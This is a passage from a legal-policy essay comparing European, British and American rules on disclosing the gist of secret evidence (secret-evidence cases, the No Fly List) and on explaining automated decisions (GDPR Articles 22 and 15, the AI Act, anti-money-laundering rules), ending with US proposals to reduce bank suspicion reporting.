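| He has a jihadi pedigree and trained as a terrorist before coming to Britain | That it is untrue | Everything |
| He attended a terrorist training camp outside the named town in April and May 2001 | That he was working in another city, with pay records or a colleague to confirm it, or that he was in the town for another reason | Who reported him, and how the service heard of it |
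| The same, and that he quarrelled with an instructor one night in front of two other trainees | Much the same | Very little, since AE can guess who the informant is |

The second version is a sufficient gist. It names an act, a place and a period, all of which AE can check against his own life. He can tell his special advocate what he finds, and the advocate can use it to challenge the closed evidence. The third version would add little to his defence and would probably expose the informant. The essence rule does not require it, because the person has a right to know the allegation but not the evidence behind it.

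Khalid's summary is close to the first version, because it mentioned an association without saying with whom. For Joan Mercer, the Ohio shop owner, one sentence would be a sufficient gist if it said that her regular cash deposits just under $10,000 look like an attempt to avoid a reporting rule. She would then know to produce her insurance policy.

### The EU court's version

The European Union's court in Luxembourg, which is separate from the one in Strasbourg, reached a similar rule from a different source, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter guarantees an effective remedy before a court, and a remedy is not effective if the person cannot tell what to contest.

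The leading case is *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2013. ZZ, a citizen of France and Algeria, had lived in Britain for fifteen years and had a British wife and eight children. The Home Secretary excluded him while he was abroad and turned him away when he came back in 2006. SIAC found that he had taken part in the activities of the Armed Islamic Group network in the mid-1990s. He knew that some of his belongings had been found in 1995, with arms and ammunition, in Belgian premises rented by a known extremist. SIAC found his evidence credible to a certain extent on other allegations, which concerned stays in Italy and Belgium, his contacts and large sums of money. But it rejected his denial of involvement with the network, for reasons it gave only in its closed judgment. According to SIAC, he had seen little of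 the case against him and nothing on "the critical issues".

The Luxembourg judges set out how a national court should handle such a case.

1. The government must prove that full disclosure would harm state security. The court does not presume it.
2. If the government fails to prove this, it may disclose the missing grounds. If it still refuses, the court decides the case on the disclosed material alone.
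3. If the government does prove it, the person must still learn the essence of the grounds. The evidence can stay secret where disclosure might endanger someone's life or reveal investigative methods.
4. The court must consider whether the secrecy makes the confidential evidence less convincing, and must draw "the appropriate conclusions" if the government withholds the essence.

The fourth step is vaguer than the House of Lords' rule because it leaves the conclusions to national law. The judges also said that disclosure of the essence must take due account of the confidentiality of the evidence, which a government might read as permission to disclose nothing in a hard case. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading when ZZ's case returned to England. According to the WLR Daily law report summary *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014), confidentiality may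 affect how the government conveys the essence but cannot justify withholding it.

Six weeks after *ZZ*, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Kadi II*. A United Nations committee had put Yassin Kadi on its al-Qaeda sanctions list in October 2001, at the request of the United States, and the EU froze his funds. At first he received neither evidence nor reasons. After the court struck down the EU's listing in 2008, the European Commission sent him the UN's summary of reasons and listed him again. The evidence stayed with the UN and the state that had supplied it, so neither Kadi nor the EU's judges saw it. The Commission, the Council and the United Kingdom argued that the summary was enough, and eleven other member states supported them.

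According to Carter-Ruck's *Kadi II ECJ confirms annulment of Mr Kadi's EU listing*, an account by his solicitors, the court found all but one of the allegations in the summary detailed enough to answer. It also held that the Commission had not violated Kadi's rights merely by failing to disclose evidence that it did not have. But Kadi had answered every allegation, and the authorities then had to support at least one. The court upheld the annulment of his EU listing because nobody had substantiated any of the reasons linking him to terrorism, according to European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013).

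A precise gist of a false allegation does little for a person who denies it if the court simply takes the government's word. *Kadi II* therefore also requires somebody to produce support for the allegation after the person has replied, and the judge must disregard the allegation if nobody does.

The court applied the essence requirement again in April 2024, in two joined Hungarian cases, C-420/22 and C-528/22. Hungary's domestic security agency had called two foreign fathers of Hungarian children a threat to national security, in opinions that gave no reasons and that the immigration authorities had to follow. Under Hungarian law, the men needed permission to see the classified information and could not use it in the proceedings even with permission. The court held that this breached EU law because the men had not received even the substance of the grounds. It did not require Hungarian courts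 to have the power to declassify documents. If the authorities refuse to disclose the information, a national judge follows the approach in *ZZ* and decides what the government can still prove without it.

### Cases where less was enough

Lord Phillips had limited the Convention rule to people at risk of consequences "as severe as" those of a control order. That limit mattered in *Tariq v Home Office* (2011). The Home Office had suspended an immigration officer after police arrested his brother and his cousin in a terrorism investigation. He sued for race and religious discrimination, and the Home Office wanted to defend itself partly with closed evidence. The UK Supreme Court held that he had no absolute right to the gist, because his liberty was not at stake and Strasbourg had long accepted more secrecy in the security vetting of employees. Lord Kerr dissented, arguing that a person's right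 to know the case against him should not depend on the kind of case.

Tariq's position also differed in practice from AF's because the Home Office was the defendant. A minister who will not disclose the gist of a control order can drop the order, but if the Home Office had dropped its evidence in Tariq's case, it might have had to pay compensation for discrimination that had not happened. Being able to withdraw makes the essence rule tolerable for governments, but that option works less well when the government is being sued.

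The Strasbourg court went further in *Regner v Czech Republic* (2017). The Czech authorities had withdrawn a senior defence ministry official's security clearance because of an intelligence report he never saw. He was given no gist of it and no special advocate. The court found no violation, by ten votes to seven. The Czech judges had read the whole file, could quash the decision, and could have ordered disclosure if they had thought the secrecy unjustified. The majority did say that the Czech courts should ideally have explained the accusations, if only briefly. A Czech court had by then convicted Regner of offences connected with defence contracts, which suggests that the secret report was broadly right. But in *A v United Kingdom* the judges had refused to accept the strength of the closed case as an excuse for withholding its gist.

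The European Court of Human Rights took a middle course in *Muhammad and Muhammad v Romania* (2020). Romania had expelled two Pakistani students as threats to national security. The men learned which articles of the law they had allegedly breached, but not what they had allegedly done. The day after the first court ruled against them, the intelligence service issued a press release describing the alleged conduct in more detail than the judges had given them. The European Court ruled for the students and set two tests for such expulsions. First, an independent authority must have found, on the facts of the case, that the secrecy was justified. Second, other safeguards must make up for what the person does not know, such as a security-cleared lawyer or a judge who actually checks the facts. The less the person knows, the stronger these safeguards must be.

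On this approach, disclosing the gist is an important safeguard but not always a minimum requirement. *Muhammad* is less strict than *AF (No 3)* and stricter than *Regner*, and the results mostly track how much the person stood to lose. A ban on flying is hard to place on that scale because it is a nuisance to someone who holidays in the next state, but a man like Khalid, with a wife and children on another continent, loses something closer to what AF lost.

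### The No Fly List in American courts

The same problem came before an American court in June 2010, when thirteen people sued in Oregon. Each had been unable to board a plane, had complained to DHS TRIP, and had received a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on any list. Some had learned of their status informally, from airline staff or FBI agents. At least four said agents had linked help with getting off the list to cooperating or working as an informant.

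In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), heard in the US District Court for the District of Oregon, the government argued that the plaintiffs could travel without flying. Stephen Persaud had done so, taking a five-day boat trip and a four-day train ride to get home for the birth of his child. Abdullatif Muthanna had set out on a 36-day journey by land and sea to join his family in Yemen, but a ship's captain, on the advice of US border officials, refused to carry him. Judge Brown held that a ban on flying makes most international travel very difficult or impossible, and that the private interest weighed heavily in the plaintiffs' favour.

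Brown used the *Mathews* balance, as the D.C. Circuit later did for Khalid, but got a different answer because she estimated its middle term, the risk of error. Officials could list somebody on reasonable suspicion, a low standard, and the traveller had no way to correct the record. She thought simple factual errors would probably survive. Review by judges did "little to cure" this, because they read the same one-sided record and asked only whether it met the same low standard. Her main disagreement with the defenders of secrecy is over this review, which they treat as the safeguard. Brown held that the procedure violated due process. She did not doubt that the government's interest was compelling, but she thought it could disclose somewhat more without damaging that interest.

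She told the government to design a new procedure that gave each plaintiff notice of their status and reasons specific enough to answer with evidence. The government could provide unclassified summaries or show the classified reasons to a security-cleared lawyer. Unlike the European minimum, her ruling allowed the government to limit the reasons or withhold them altogether in some cases, if it considered the risk individually and a court could review the decision.

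In October 2014 the government told seven of the thirteen plaintiffs that they were not on the No Fly List. It did not say whether they had ever been on it, so this is only suggestive. In 2015 it introduced the present DHS TRIP procedure, with its confirmation letters and unclassified summaries, for citizens and permanent residents. Foreigners who are not permanent residents still get the old answer. Four of the plaintiffs stayed on the list and argued that the new letters were not enough. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against them. It held that the government had told them enough to respond and did not have to give them all of its reasons, the underlying evidence or a live hearing.

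American courts therefore accept the idea of a gist but do not guarantee its quality. The D.C. Circuit's cases go back to *Jifry v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2004), about two foreign pilots whose American licences the government had revoked on classified grounds. The court thought that substitute safeguards "may be impracticable", and the same word appears in the decision against Busic that the court followed in Khalid's case. The two pilots had not flown commercially in the United States for years, and the court thought that their interest in flying foreign aircraft abroad mattered far less than the danger. Brown distinguished *Jifry* on that ground, because a citizen trying to come home has much more to lose.

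The best American evidence that a partial reason can be enough is the case of Tarhuni, who got off the list after answering the government's concern about his trip to Libya. He did not learn what he was supposed to have done there or who had reported it, but knowing which trip to describe was enough. AF and ZZ also had some success against the allegations they knew about, and lost on the secret ones. These cases fit the claim that people can only explain what they have been asked about, but they don't prove that gists often correct errors. The government may have disclosed its weaker points and held back the stronger ones, and it did not publish its reasons for clearing Tarhuni.

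The government can avoid giving reasons by taking a person off the No Fly List. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen who had emigrated from Sudan, learned at the US embassy there in 2009 that he was on the list. By his account, two FBI agents offered to help him get off it if he would inform on members of his mosque in Portland, and he refused. He then went to the United Arab Emirates, where, he says, the authorities held him for 106 days at the FBI's request. He sued, and in 2016 the government took him off the list without explanation and asked the court to dismiss the case. An official later declared that the government would not list him again based on "currently available information".

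In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously let the lawsuit continue. A defendant who stops the challenged conduct must show that it cannot reasonably be expected to resume. Justice Gorsuch called this a "formidable burden", according to Howe (2024), *Supreme Court rules no fly list dispute can go forward*. The government's declaration did not address what would happen if Fikre did the same things again, and he could not avoid doing them because he did not know what they were. The ACLU (2023) had argued in a brief that the government should have to give a lasting assurance that it would not relist someone for materially the same reasons.

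The ruling keeps the government from ending a case merely by removing the name, but it does not require the government to give Fikre its reasons. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Kavanaugh, wrote separately that the government need not disclose classified information to show that a case is over.

### When the gist would reveal the source

Governments object that disclosing an allegation sometimes reveals its source. In the invented example about AE, if forty men trained at the camp, a gist that names the camp leaves him with 39 possible informants. But if the allegation concerns something he said in a room with two other people, any gist specific enough for him to answer narrows the informant down to one of those two. Khalid's suspicion about his mother raises the same difficulty.

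Supporters of the essence rule accept that the details sometimes cannot be separated from the sources. Lord Hope expected such cases, and said that if there were many of them "the system is unsustainable". The rule then makes the government choose between keeping the informant secret and keeping the restriction on the suspect. Hoffmann objects that this choice may leave a dangerous person free, and no argument can remove that risk entirely.

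Governments may overstate how often they face this problem. In *AF (No 3)* the special advocates said that judges treated a disclosure as harmful even if it might merely harden a suspicion the person already had, so a man who guessed that the authorities were tapping his phone could not get the government to confirm it. Judges gave no weight to how much the information would help his defence. Under those rules the government won the vast majority of disputes, often by arguing that a whole category of information was sensitive. Baroness Hale had observed in the 2007 case that authorities elsewhere, "if pushed", had found that they could disclose more than they first thought. That was her impression, not a measurement, but a government has no reason to look for a safer wording if it loses nothing by refusing to disclose.

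The choice is also less stark for the No Fly List than for detention. The government offered six of the thirteen Oregon plaintiffs a one-time waiver to fly home, and it let Khalid fly once in 2022, so officials can sometimes find a way to let a listed person fly. One supervised trip falls short of unrestricted travel, and repeating it would take money and staff. But where disclosing the gist would expose an informant, the government could consider letting the person fly under extra precautions instead of imposing a permanent ban that they cannot answer.

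## The case for explaining automated decisions, and the exceptions

Most automated refusals involve neither terrorism suspects nor informants who need protection. For example, a lender's software may give an applicant too low a score, and the lender's own staff may not know why the score is low. Consumer groups and many data protection lawyers hold that anyone who uses software to make a decision about a person owes that person an explanation.

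BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that consumers who cannot see how a company reached a decision cannot tell whether it was justified, spot a mistake or discrimination in it, or judge whether to complain. BEUC also expects a duty to explain decisions to change how companies behave before anyone complains, because a company that must disclose its criteria has a reason to drop the unfair ones.

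The essence rule entitles a person to know the accusation against them. An explanation in BEUC's sense instead covers which of the person's data the system used and how those data led to the result. Someone refused a loan needs that more than a gist of an accusation, because nobody has accused them of anything. European Union law goes furthest in granting such explanations, but most of its guarantees have exceptions for suspected crimes.

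### Two articles of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, puts duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. Article 22 gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. A controller can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

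A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person contest the decision, give their view, and get a human to intervene. Where a law authorises the decision, the person gets whatever safeguards that law provides. The GDPR's preamble gives fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as an example of what a law might authorise, so lawmakers can choose the safeguards for fraud systems.

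Article 15 gives people the right to access their own data. Under paragraph (1)(h), a person subject to an Article 22 decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

That guarantee depends on the word "solely". Suppose Joan Mercer ran her shop in Vienna and an Austrian bank closed her account the way her Ohio bank did. Software raised the alert, but an analyst wrote it up and a committee decided what to do. On a literal reading, people made the decision, so the bank would not have to explain to her how the software works.

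### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's Court of Justice loosened the literal reading in *SCHUFA Holding*, decided on 7 December 2023. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving information about them from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, and the applicant asked SCHUFA what that information was based on. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described in broad terms how it calculated scores, but refused to disclose which items it took into account or their weights, claiming trade secrecy. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

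The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German judges who referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. If the score did not count as a decision, there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the agency would owe no explanation and the lender would usually not know how the agency had calculated the score.

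This test depends on how closely people follow the software. SCHUFA was an outside agency, so it is uncertain how far the test applies within a single bank. If it does apply there, Article 22 would oddly cover a filter whose alerts analysts nearly always follow but not a crude one whose alerts they mostly dismiss, even though customers of the bank with the crude filter are more likely to be wrongly flagged.

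Mercer's better argument would be about the closure itself, if a counting rule triggered it automatically.

### A ten-euro phone contract

The Court of Justice of the EU settled what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman, whom the judges call CK, a contract costing €10 a month because it concluded from an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria that she could not be relied on to pay.

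CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to tell her how the assessment worked. The company challenged the order, saying that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. It had given her a score and said that it weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK in October 2019, finding that she could not understand from this how the company had arrived at her score.

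According to the information CK received, her credit standing was very good, yet the phone operator had rejected her as a credit risk.

CK then tried to have the ruling enforced. The City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, decided the company had done enough, although it had sent her nothing new. She challenged that decision in Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company should hand over. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required this much disclosure.

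The Court of Justice reasoned that information about an automated decision is meant to help people exercise their rights to express their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do without understanding the reasons for it. Article 15(1)(h) therefore grants "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated system worked and of the result it produced.

- It must describe the procedure and principles that the company actually applied, so that the person can tell which of their data it used.
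- It must be concise, easy to obtain and intelligible. A complex system does not excuse the company from explaining it.
- Handing over "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step.
- Where the result the company reported differs from the one it really used, it must explain the difference.

The judges suggested one form of explanation that a national court might accept, which is to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. An invented scoring rule shows why this can be more useful than the formula. Suppose an agency calculates

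$$s = 5 \times \min(y, 5) + a + p$$

where $y$ is the number of years at the current address, $a$ is a number of points for age and $p$ is a number of points for past payments. The phone operator turns down anyone below 50. An applicant has 20 points for age and 20 for payments, and the agency's file has her at her address for one year, so her score is 45.

In fact she has lived there for six years, and the file is out of date. If the agency sends her only the formula, she puts in her six years, gets 65 and still doesn't know why she was refused. If it tells her that one more year at her address would have taken her to 50 and got her the contract, she can see that something is wrong with its record of her address. She can also ask for the data themselves. The Court of Justice pointed out that the opening words of Article 15(1) already give people that right, so that they can check whether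 the data are correct.

The judges did not give CK the expert's list of other people's scores, so the Vienna court's concern is only partly resolved. That court had pointed out that a company could send a false explanation and the person would have no way to know. CK was lucky in that the explanation she received plainly contradicted the refusal.

### What happens to a claimed trade secret

A company that wants to withhold information to protect a trade secret or another person's data must submit the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian statute had, as a rule, denied access wherever it would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that such a rule is precluded by EU law, which requires the interests to be weighed case by case and does not let a member state fix the result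 in advance. The Court added that the outcome should not be a refusal to provide any information at all.

This resembles the D.C. Circuit's approach in Khalid's case because officials or judges read material that the affected person does not see. But the Court of Justice required that the person be told something, and disclosing a scoring formula would not endanger an informant.

More than five years passed between CK's first court victory and the Luxembourg ruling, which judges in Vienna then had to apply. Few people would persist that long over a phone contract. According to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of 'abusive' request for access*, the Luxembourg court ruled in March 2026 that a company may refuse a request made solely to seek compensation for a breach of the GDPR. That exception should not apply to someone who wants to know why a company turned them down.

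### The trouble with explaining a fraud filter

Telling people what would have changed the result works well for credit, where most of the changes are harmless or even desirable. A borrower who learns that they were refused a loan because of missed payments may start paying on time. When a system looks for crime, the same kind of explanation shows people how to evade it.

If a bank used the FFIEC manual's filter for cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000, the equivalent explanation would be that deposits of $6,900 would not have triggered it. A launderer could immediately use that to avoid the filter. It would be of little use to Mercer, who deposits whatever the shop takes in. The one-sentence gist that would help her need not mention any threshold.

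The kind of explanation that most helps a loan applicant is close to the worst kind for a fraud system to give. Telling the person briefly what they are suspected of would do less harm and often more good. EU lawmakers mostly did not distinguish between these kinds of explanation, and instead wrote a right to an explanation with exceptions.

### Article 23 of the GDPR

Article 23 lets the EU or a member state pass a law restricting the rights in Articles 12 to 22, including the right to an explanation. Permitted purposes include national security, the prevention and detection of crime, and the protection of other people's rights. The law must respect the essence, or core, of fundamental rights and be "a necessary and proportionate measure in a democratic society".

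The restriction has to come from legislation, so a bank cannot rely on Article 23 if it simply prefers to stay silent. A law that imposes a restriction must, where relevant, provide for informing people about it, "unless that may be prejudicial to the purpose of the restriction". A person may therefore never learn that a restriction applies to them. This exception fits reports of suspicion, because telling a customer that a special restriction covers their file would reveal that a report exists.

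The EU's existing anti-money-laundering directive uses this power. It requires member states to restrict customers' access to their own data as far as is necessary and proportionate to protect inquiries into money laundering. Without such a restriction, a customer could send the bank a data request every month and learn from the reply whether the bank had reported them.

The Austrian trade secret ruling does not give critics an easy way to challenge the secrecy of suspicion reports, because Austria had settled in advance a balance that EU law left open, whereas the EU's own legislators chose secrecy for these reports. A challenger would have to show that their choice violates the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. That may be hard for a report alone, because a customer has little to challenge in court until the bank closes the account or freezes the money.

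### Article 76(5) of the money laundering regulation

Regulation 2024/1624 will apply directly to banks in every EU member state from 10 July 2027. Its Article 76(5) is the most specific provision anywhere on automated decisions by banks looking for dirty money. The text, in Springlex's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), allows banks to make decisions that result from automated processes or AI, under certain conditions.

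1. The system may use only data that the bank obtained through its customer checks under the regulation.
2. A decision to take on, refuse or keep a customer needs "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision". So does a decision to refuse a one-off transaction or to change how closely the bank checks the customer.
3. The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, "except in relation to a report as referred to in Article 69". Article 69 is the duty to report suspicions to the authorities.

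This is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR because it omits the word "solely". A decision that begins with a software alert and passes through a committee could well count as one "resulting from automated processes". The second condition has no exception for reports, so a European bank that closed accounts automatically after a second report would probably be in breach, because somebody would have to consider whether the closure was right. A customer in Mercer's position in Europe would benefit considerably from that review if the person doing it phoned her.

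The exception in the third condition is harder to interpret. On a narrow reading, it covers only the decision to file a report, so the bank would still have to explain why it closed the account. On a broad reading, it covers any decision connected with a report, so the bank would not have to explain the closure either.

The broad reading has a practical flaw. Suppose a bank closes 100 accounts in a month, 40 of them after filing a report. If it explains only the other 60 closures, each of the 40 customers can work out that the bank has reported them. To avoid tipping them off, the bank has to treat all 100 customers alike. It can explain none of the closures, which deprives 60 people of an explanation that the regulation grants them, or it can explain every closure by describing the transactions that worried it, without mentioning reports. Only the second option respects both halves of the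 sentence, and it fits the narrow reading. Bank lawyers may still prefer the broad reading, since employees risk a penalty for revealing too much but usually not for revealing too little.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, such as deciding who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) gives the text of a further right. If an organisation bases a decision on the output of one of these systems, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, the person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system". They can also learn the main elements of the decision. (Systems that help to run critical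 infrastructure are exempt.)

Article 86 covers decisions that people make with a machine's help. According to the Act's preamble, the decision need only be based mainly on the system's output. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so BEUC concludes that the GDPR takes precedence wherever it already gives a right to an explanation. Article 86 therefore matters most when, for example, a loan officer sees a model's recommendation and has real freedom to reject it.

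Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enlightenment 4.0*, a report for Austria's consumer protection ministry, that the Act does not specify what information companies must provide. Bulgarian courts have put that question to the Court of Justice. In a dispute between the phone company Yettel and a customer, the judge asked whether the court could demand the source code and whether the customer could insist on a human review (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making*, 2025). In another case, described by EU Law Radar, the court asked whether it is enough for an expert to have verified the result from professional experience.

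Article 86(2) removes the right to an explanation where "exceptions from, or restrictions to, the obligation" to give one follow from EU law or from national law that complies with it. The rule that reports of suspicion must be kept secret is such a restriction.

The other limit is in Annex III itself, which includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". A bank's fraud filter is therefore not high-risk on that ground, and the bank's customers get no explanation of its decisions under Article 86. Monitoring for money laundering is not among the listed banking uses. The Act's preamble also keeps the administrative work of financial intelligence units out of the high-risk category for law enforcement. By contrast, Annex III covers decisions to grant, reduce or revoke public benefits, which includes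 a benefits agency's use of AI to decide whether to stop someone's payments.

The European Commission reviewed the list in May 2026 and saw no immediate need to change it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. Holistic AI's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, which reproduces the amended timetable, shows no exception for it. But the EU amended the Act a week before the start date, in a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the amendments may have left the right with nothing to apply to.

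*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) leaves Article 86 unchanged but postpones the rules on high-risk systems in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. According to National Law Review, the date for the uses in Annex III, which include credit assessment, moves from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

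Section 1, which is postponed until December 2027, contains the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk. A lender could argue that until then no system is legally "high-risk" and so nobody can use Article 86. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III, and that the list already exists. The lender's argument seems stronger, because Section 1 also lets some listed systems avoid being classed as high-risk, and until it applies nobody can say for certain which ones do.

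The omnibus also changed the rules for older systems. For a high-risk system already on the market or in service before the high-risk rules start, the new Article 111(2) applies the Act to operators only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that installed a credit model in 2026 and left it unchanged might never owe an explanation under Article 86, although it would still owe one under the GDPR if the model effectively made the decision. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

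People also need to know that a system took part in a decision before they can ask about it. Article 26(11) of the Act requires organisations to tell them, but that duty has been postponed until December 2027. Until then, an applicant may have a right to ask about a system but no right to be told that it was used. Enforcement is also patchy, as several member states had yet to appoint supervisory authorities when the Future of Privacy Forum described the amended timetable.

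A second omnibus, not yet law, would amend the GDPR. The Commission proposed replacing Article 22's prohibition, which has exceptions, with a more permissive rule. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported in March 2026 that the member states' first compromise draft had dropped the change. The member states settled their position in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that negotiations with the European Parliament come next. Article 22 and the two rulings on it stand until those negotiations end.

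### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Companies may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people, and the strict limits remain only where the decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. In return, Article 22C requires companies to tell people about significant automated decisions and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

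Sargeant, in *Mind the Gap*, thinks this is a poor substitute. Article 22C covers a decision only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and Sargeant, a legal scholar at Cambridge, expects some companies to add a token human check to get out of the duty. Her other objection is that people may receive only general information when they need an explanation of their own case. The British right of access still covers the logic of automated decisions, and British judges may take account of *Dun & Bradstreet*. They do not have to follow it, because the Court of Justice decided it after Brexit. Organisations can also withhold information if giving it would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. (Separate regulations govern what a bank must tell a customer whose account it closes.)

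Sargeant would prefer a right to reasons for any refusal of credit, whether a person or a machine decided. The United States has had roughly this right since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days. A lender that refuses credit must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Citing its internal policy or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

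In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders using algorithms that a complicated model does not excuse a vague reason, and that they may not simply tick the nearest reason on a sample form. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 as part of a general retreat from guidance. Whatever weight the two circulars still carry, they only interpreted the law. A lender's duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation.

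The American rule has an advantage over the European one because a lender cannot avoid it by adding a human signature, and the applicant does not have to prove that a machine decided. But it covers only credit, so it does not help Mercer, whose bank closed a deposit account. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, entitles people who go through an automated credit check to a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of it and a review by a human.

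### What each person may learn

EU payment law requires a bank that refuses a payment, including for suspected fraud, to notify the customer and, if possible, give the reasons and explain how to correct a factual mistake, unless another law forbids it. The GDPR may add little, since a single declined card payment probably does not affect anyone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, though a frozen salary might.

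People on watchlists have even weaker rights to an explanation. The GDPR does not apply to national security work. Police forces follow a separate directive that lets them refuse a person access to a file, though a data protection authority may then check it on the person's behalf. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security.

| | EU | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
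| Refused loan | The data used and how they led to the refusal, if a score in effect decided; under the consumer credit rules, an explanation of any automated check | That an automated decision took place, with a chance to contest it; some information about its logic on request | The specific main reasons, whoever or whatever decided |
| Bank's suspicion report | Nothing about the report; from July 2027 probably an explanation if the bank closes the account | Nothing, if telling the customer is likely to prejudice an investigation | Nothing, including whether a SAR exists; the bank may discuss the transactions |
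| Fraud block | That the bank refused the payment and, if possible, why; no explanation under the AI Act for financial fraud systems | Much the same under payment law, less anything likely to prejudice crime detection | No general right to a reason; the bank can usually mention suspected fraud |
| Watchlist match | Usually nothing directly; a data protection authority may be able to check a police file | Usually nothing, because of the national security exemption | Citizens and permanent residents can learn whether they are on the No Fly List and may get an unclassified summary; others learn neither |

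## The case for keeping fewer reasons secret

Secrecy rules override the European rights to an explanation, and most American bank customers and travellers have no such right. Some critics therefore think lawmakers should change the secrecy rules. They doubt that better procedures can make up for the secrecy, and want governments to keep fewer reasons secret or do less to people on secret grounds.

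These critics disagree about what to change. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the Institute for Justice, a nonprofit law firm, object to the reports that banks must make on their customers. Others would keep the reports but make banks explain every account closure, or put a time limit on the secrecy. Campaigners for the freedom to travel want the government to get a court order before it bars anyone from flying.

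They share a worry about accusations that nobody can examine. Anthony (2026), a research fellow at Cato, told a House subcommittee in May about Anna Checkhovich, who works for the Anti-Corruption Foundation, a Russian opposition group. The Russian government had labelled the group a terrorist organisation, and Anthony said Checkhovich lost a US bank account as a result. If the bank told a customer in her position who had accused her, she could quickly explain why the accuser is unreliable. Secrecy also encourages rumours. Hill (2025) told the Senate Banking Committee that persistent rumours of de-banking undercut public trust in bank supervisors, and thought this reason enough to consider reform.

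### Fewer reports

The smallest change Anthony proposes is to raise the dollar thresholds for reports. Anthony (2026) calculates in *Understanding Debanking* that the $10,000 limit for cash reports, which Congress wrote into law in 1970, would be at least $86,000 today if it had kept up with inflation. Joan Mercer's $8,500 deposits look like structuring only because they are close to the limit. A discussion draft that Senator Thom Tillis published in October 2025 would raise the limit to $45,000, far above her deposits. His office argues that the old limits make banks file too many reports, and so make them more likely to drop customers over ordinary transactions. The STREAMLINE Act, introduced in the Senate the same month, would also raise the limits for cash reports and SARs, according to *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape* (Senator Kennedy's office, 2025).

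The drawback is that a drug dealer could deposit $40,000 in cash a day without triggering an automatic report. The bank would still have to file a suspicious activity report if the money looked suspicious, so the police would lose less information than one might expect from the $40,000 figure.

Anthony would rather end the reports altogether, so that police would need a warrant to get someone's bank records. His broadest option is to repeal the whole Bank Secrecy Act and let banks decide what to ask customers and when to alert the authorities. Knowingly helping a criminal would still be illegal.

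Two sets of bills would make most of this change. Senators Mike Lee and Rick Scott introduced the Saving Privacy Act in February 2025 (Senator Mike Lee's office, *Lee Introduces the Saving Privacy Act for 119th Congress*, 2025). The 2024 version would have repealed suspicious activity reporting, according to Consumer Choice Center's *Reform the Bank Secrecy Act to better protect consumer financial privacy*. PolicySoup's *S. 809 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the new version as still in committee, and the House companion has not advanced past committee either. The Bank Privacy Reform Act in the House would end the reports and make the records available only through a search warrant, according to LegiPlex's *Us Congress Senate Bill SB809*. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse.

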